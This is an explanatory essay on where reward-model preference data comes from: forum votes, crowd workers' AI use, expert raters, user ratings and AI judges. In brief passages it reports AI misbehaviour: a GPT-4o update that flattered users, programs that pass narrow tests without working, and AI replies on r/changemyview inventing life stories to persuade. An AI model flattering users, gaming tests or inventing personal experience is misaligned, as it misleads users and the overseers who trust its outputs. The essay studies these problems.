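Suppose two people answer the same programming question. Answer A appears after five minutes and gets 40 upvotes. Answer B appears the next day and gets 25. If 2,000 readers saw A and only 500 saw B, then 2% of A's readers upvoted it, compared with 5% of B's. A developer who compared only the totals would record that people preferred A, when they actually preferred B.

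Developers rarely know how many people read each answer, but posting times are public. If an answer gets more votes than one posted a day earlier, extra exposure can't explain its lead. The *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)* (Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses this reasoning to infer a preference between two Reddit comments only when the later one has the higher score. It contains 385,000 pairs from 18 subreddits, all from posts made before 2023. In one pair, about taking raspberries apart, a comment suggesting an enzyme scored 340, while a comment about fading stains, posted two seconds earlier, scored 166.

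The rule discards every pair in which the better comment came first. It also can't remove herding, because Reddit shows comments' scores and high scores attract more upvotes.

A developer also has to decide how much weight to give the size of a lead. Treating every pair as a clear win teaches the reward model that 41 votes to 40 is as decisive as 340 to 166. *VPO* (2024) instead uses both scores to set a target probability. If the target were A's share of the combined score, the raspberry pair would give 340/506, or 67%, and training would aim for a reward gap of ln(340/166), or 0.72 points, compared with 0.02 for 41 to 40.

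### How developers have used community judgments

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes an early large-scale use of these records at Anthropic. The researchers added a stage between ordinary pretraining and the final training of a preference model, their name for a reward model. In this stage the model learned from 5.8 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments and 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages.

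Each Stack Exchange answer got a score of log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker had accepted it. An unaccepted answer with 7 upvotes scores 3 and one with 15 scores 4, so acceptance is worth about as much as doubling the votes. Unaccepted answers with 8 and 10 upvotes both score 3, so they don't form a pair. On Reddit, the comment with more upvotes counted as better, and the method as described makes no correction for posting time. The Wikipedia pairs came from edits that reverted "suspected vandalism", with the restored version labelled as better.

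They then trained the models further on small sets of judgments about summaries, everyday situations and ethics. With only 500 pairs, models above roughly a billion parameters did significantly better if they had been through the community stage, while smaller ones didn't seem to benefit. The advantage was smaller with 5,000 pairs.

Models gained more from simple "good" and "bad" labels than from the communities' detailed rankings. Converting each ranked pair into these labels raised accuracy on later tasks by about 5 percentage points with 500 pairs. Askell and colleagues think that a model trained on one community's rankings has to unlearn part of them for the next task. Training on the preferences alone also transferred poorly, perhaps because the model picked up trivial features such as length. It had to learn to write the better text as well.

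In a more recent example, Wang, Lin and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team (*WorldPM*, 2025) first trained the same model on votes from different forums and tested how well it recognised better responses. RewardBench and RM-Bench are standard tests for reward models, and the last column uses choices that people made between chatbot replies.

| Votes from | RewardBench | RM-Bench | People's choices |
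|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 84.4 | 72.5 | 62.8 |
| Stack Exchange's mathematics site only | 83.3 | 75.0 | 62.9 |
| Reddit | 77.0 | 60.7 | 55.1 |
| Quora | 69.0 | 60.9 | 60.2 |

A model trained on votes for mathematics answers did almost as well on general conversation as one trained on votes from the whole Stack Exchange network, so what it learned was not mainly about mathematics. The team then trained on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. More data steadily improved the model's ability to spot factual errors and off-topic answers, but made no consistent difference on matters of taste. Adding the resulting model to Alibaba's internal training process raised scores on the company's own tests by 4% to 8%.

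This is good evidence that forum votes were still useful to a leading developer in 2025. But those votes came from an archive going back to 2008, so the result doesn't show that the developer needed new ones.

### What votes never measured well

A vote shows that someone liked an answer, which is only loosely related to whether the answer is true. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one. They name r/AskHistorians as an exception because its moderators expect citations, but it supplies only 0.9% of their comment pairs. Reddit's users are also disproportionately male and from Western, English-speaking countries.

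Stack Exchange has similar problems despite its stricter format. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, tried to separate an answer's quality from the circumstances in which people voted on it. In their model, the probability that a vote is positive is the logistic function of

*q* + *λR* + *νL* + *β*/(1 + *D*),

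where *q* is the answer's quality, *R* is the share of its earlier votes that were positive, *L* is its length relative to the others, and *D* is its position on the page. The method estimates the other effects and removes them to leave *q*.

The adjusted rankings agreed better with the tone of readers' comments and with quality ratings than the site's own rankings did. But GPT-4o both assessed the tone and produced the ratings, so the test shows that the method moves human votes closer to GPT-4o's assessments, which may or may not be more accurate.

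*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) notes earlier findings that Reddit upvotes also depend partly on writing style. Voters seldom see an answer to the wrong question, so votes contain few examples of irrelevance. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023), a model trained only on Stack Exchange upvotes scored well-supported AI answers below irrelevant answers to related questions. Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that much more data reduces this weakness.

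### What is lost when people stop judging

Many community judgments come from people with something at stake. Someone who accepts an answer on Stack Overflow usually had the problem and may have tried the solution. A hired rater can read the answers carefully but usually doesn't have the broken program to test them on. Users can also offer some of their own reputation points as a bounty for a good answer. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) uses these bounty awards as a record of preference, with 7,103 winning answers and 16,395 losing ones from Stack Overflow.

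New judgments of this kind are now scarce. People asked 969 questions on Stack Overflow in September 2026. If each eventually produced one usable pair, the site would need nearly 1,300 years at that rate to match the 15 million pairs that Alibaba took from the whole network. Experienced contributors have also left, which probably lowers the quality of the remaining votes, though nobody has measured this.

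People often explain their judgments in comments and edit summaries. A developer learns far more from a comment that an answer "fails on empty files" than from a downvote, and the next reader can check the claim. Private raters may explain their ratings too, but outsiders can't read or challenge those explanations.

Public discussion also preserves disagreement. Five upvotes and five downvotes add up to zero, the same as no votes, but competing answers and comments show what people disagreed about. Disagreement often reflects real ambiguity. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowd workers disagreed more about texts that had already divided trained coders. They also disagreed more about texts that AI models labeled inconsistently, so developers may be able to predict some of this disagreement without asking people.

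Votes on AI text have some value, since developers pay people to compare model outputs. But the votes can mislead when voters think they are judging a person's experience. On r/changemyview, the Zurich researchers' AI replies, some with invented life stories, changed minds far more often than typical human comments. A reward model trained on those successes could learn to favor invented life stories. Posts from that subreddit make up about 11% of the Stanford pairs, but they predate the experiment.

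Reverts have become harder to interpret too. English Wikipedia's editors may now remove AI-written text even if its sources support it. A developer who treats every such revert as evidence of bad content would train the reward model to penalise a chatbot's style even when the facts are right.

### Whether paid feedback still comes from people

Developers can pay for judgments that volunteers no longer give, but paid workers can use chatbots too. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, a dollar each to summarise medical abstracts (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They trained a detector specifically for this task and estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries. Keystroke records supported the result, since the detector flagged none of the five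 summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

That was a small sample, and summarising is easy to hand to a chatbot. Newer studies give very different figures. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) examined pasting and typing in a survey about drones. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used keystrokes to find answers that participants couldn't have typed. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study funded by Prolific, which recruits research participants.

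| Study | Where people worked | Sample | Suspected AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, 2023 | Mechanical Turk | 46 summaries | 33–46% |
| Xu and Malkin, 2025 data | Mechanical Turk | 49 people | 83.7% |
| Xu and Malkin, 2025 data | Prolific | 50 people | 8% |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, 2025 data | Prolific | 928 people | about 9% |
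| Prolific-funded study, 2026 | Mechanical Turk | about 400 responses | about 16% |
| Prolific-funded study, 2026 | 12 other companies | about 4,800 responses | under 1% |

The Prolific-funded study looked mainly for software that completes surveys by itself, so its low figures don't rule out people pasting answers from a chatbot. Prolific also has a financial interest in the result and hasn't let outside researchers test its detection tool. The two independent studies of Prolific both found rates of 8% to 9%, so that range is fairly believable for surveys in mid-2025.

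Other numbers measure different things. Nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users told researchers that they had used a language model for some of their survey work, Stanford GSB reports, but that counts anyone who had ever done so. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes signs of AI in up to 45% of submissions at one laboratory, which was the worst case there and not an average. Of 100 researchers with experience of collecting free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones, according to Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*

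None of these studies measured how often workers use a chatbot to choose between two responses, the task that produces most preference data. Workers who do this leave no text to examine. They could use chatbots less often than for writing, because clicking takes little effort anyway, or more often, because it is harder to catch.

A chatbot's choice may be more accurate than a bored worker's. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, AI labels agreed with trained coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another, and crowd workers did worse. But a developer who pays several people wants independent opinions. If five raters are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, the majority is right 94% of the time. If all five submit the same answer from a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, the majority is also right only 80% of the time. *Prevalence and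 Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* reports that AI use makes workers' output more alike.

Data firms check for this in several ways. Prolific monitors more than 15 behaviours, such as pasting and switching tabs, and reports a false positive rate of 0.6% in its own tests. Blocking copy and paste is less promising, because Xu and Malkin found that it lowered the quality of answers on Mechanical Turk. Suspected AI use on Prolific fell from four people in 50 to none when people were asked not to use it, but that could be chance.

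At firms that work for OpenAI, reviewers look for repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and very fast work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes instructions that forbid reviewers from using AI detectors, on the grounds that they are unreliable, and from explaining their suspicions, because that would help people hide AI use. Mercor, one of these firms, bans AI use in its contracts and removes people it catches. One contractor told Cox that people are removed for this "all the time", but nobody has published a rate.

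Some people give bad feedback without using AI. One contractor admitted choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in data workers' accounts, so a firm may not know who is giving the feedback.

### What developers rely on now

AI developers increasingly hire specialists. Ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) reports that about 30,000 professionals work through Mercor each week. They write prompts and ideal answers, then list detailed criteria for judging other answers. AI companies have spent billions of dollars on such criteria because most professional work has no objective test. Developers can therefore get expert judgment on the tasks they choose, which they can't do with a forum.

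Working conditions don't always favour careful judgment. One writer's project stopped without warning two days after she started. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes a *Guardian* report in which raters of Google's AI complained of ever tighter deadlines. Written criteria also leave out whatever the expert didn't think to list, and a model can learn to meet them without doing the job well.

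Users' ratings and chat logs are a second source of judgments. Users have real problems, as people on Stack Overflow do, but they also like praise. Suppose 60% of users prefer a flattering reply to a frank one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the flattering reply scores 0.41 points higher. If the developer always trains towards the higher score, the AI can learn to flatter constantly, even though users only mildly prefer it. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, and later said that a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed.

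*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors whom OpenAI now pays to read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wanted, and rate and criticise several possible replies. Their instructions include making ChatGPT less sycophantic. Anthropic confirmed that it uses human review too. OpenAI's contractors don't see usernames, but the company concedes that its software for removing personal details can miss some. The contractors usually can't ask the user whether the advice worked.

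Automatic tests avoid flattery. If a model writes a program, software can run it and reward the model when the program passes. But a test checks only certain cases. If it covers only the squares of 2 and 3, a program that returns 4 and 9 will pass without being able to square anything else. Reward models can be gamed in a similar way. Askell and colleagues had models pick the best of many generated programs, and in some cases having more programs to choose from made the choice worse, because the models had more chances to pick one that only looked right.

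AI models also do much of the judging. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a document that explains how the model should behave and why. Claude uses it to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses, which can help train later versions. Publishing the constitution makes the standard public, and using Claude lets the company apply it to far more responses than people could read. But a model that misunderstands a principle may repeat the mistake in every ranking, and later versions can learn it. Anthropic warns of a gap between the behavior it intended when writing the constitution and how its models behave.

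Human judgments can still guide AI judgments. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models labelled pairs using the human annotators' guidelines and up to eight labelled examples. A few careful human labels can influence a very large number of AI labels this way, so an error in one of those examples does more damage than an error in an ordinary vote.

### How far alignment depends on public communities

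Anthropic documented using community votes in its 2021 research, and Alibaba documented using them in its 2025 training process. Meta's 2023 paper on its Llama 2 models also lists Stack Exchange votes and the Stanford pairs among the data for its reward models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not said publicly whether they used community votes for the models they released in 2026. Even the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

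The leading developers probably depend very little on new votes. They can reuse the old ones, and they mostly need judgments of their own models' output. The same textbook explains that preference data works best when the responses come from a closely related model, because each model's responses have their own patterns. For example, a vote on two human answers can't show whether people prefer Claude's latest phrasing to its previous one.

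AI judges probably depend more on the communities' text, though this is harder to establish. They have to learn to recognize a good explanation or a fair objection, and years of public argument on these sites are a plausible source. Those arguments remain in the archives, so a loss of new human discussion would first affect judgments about new subjects.

Smaller developers and academic researchers stand to lose more because they can't hire 30,000 professionals. Wang and colleagues found that pretraining on votes helped most when other preference data was scarce. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) still uses four subreddits from the Stanford collection, and Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* adds Stack Exchange. These collections will become outdated, because preferences from 2022 don't cover advice about a 2026 program.

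Outsiders are also losing a way to check the developers' work. Anyone can look up a disputed answer on Stack Overflow, read the objections and see how the votes changed. When raters judge answers inside Project Lily, only OpenAI and its contractors can see who the raters were and what instructions they followed. A company could reduce the problem by publishing a sample of its preference data, including the raters' reasons and disagreements, with users' personal details removed.
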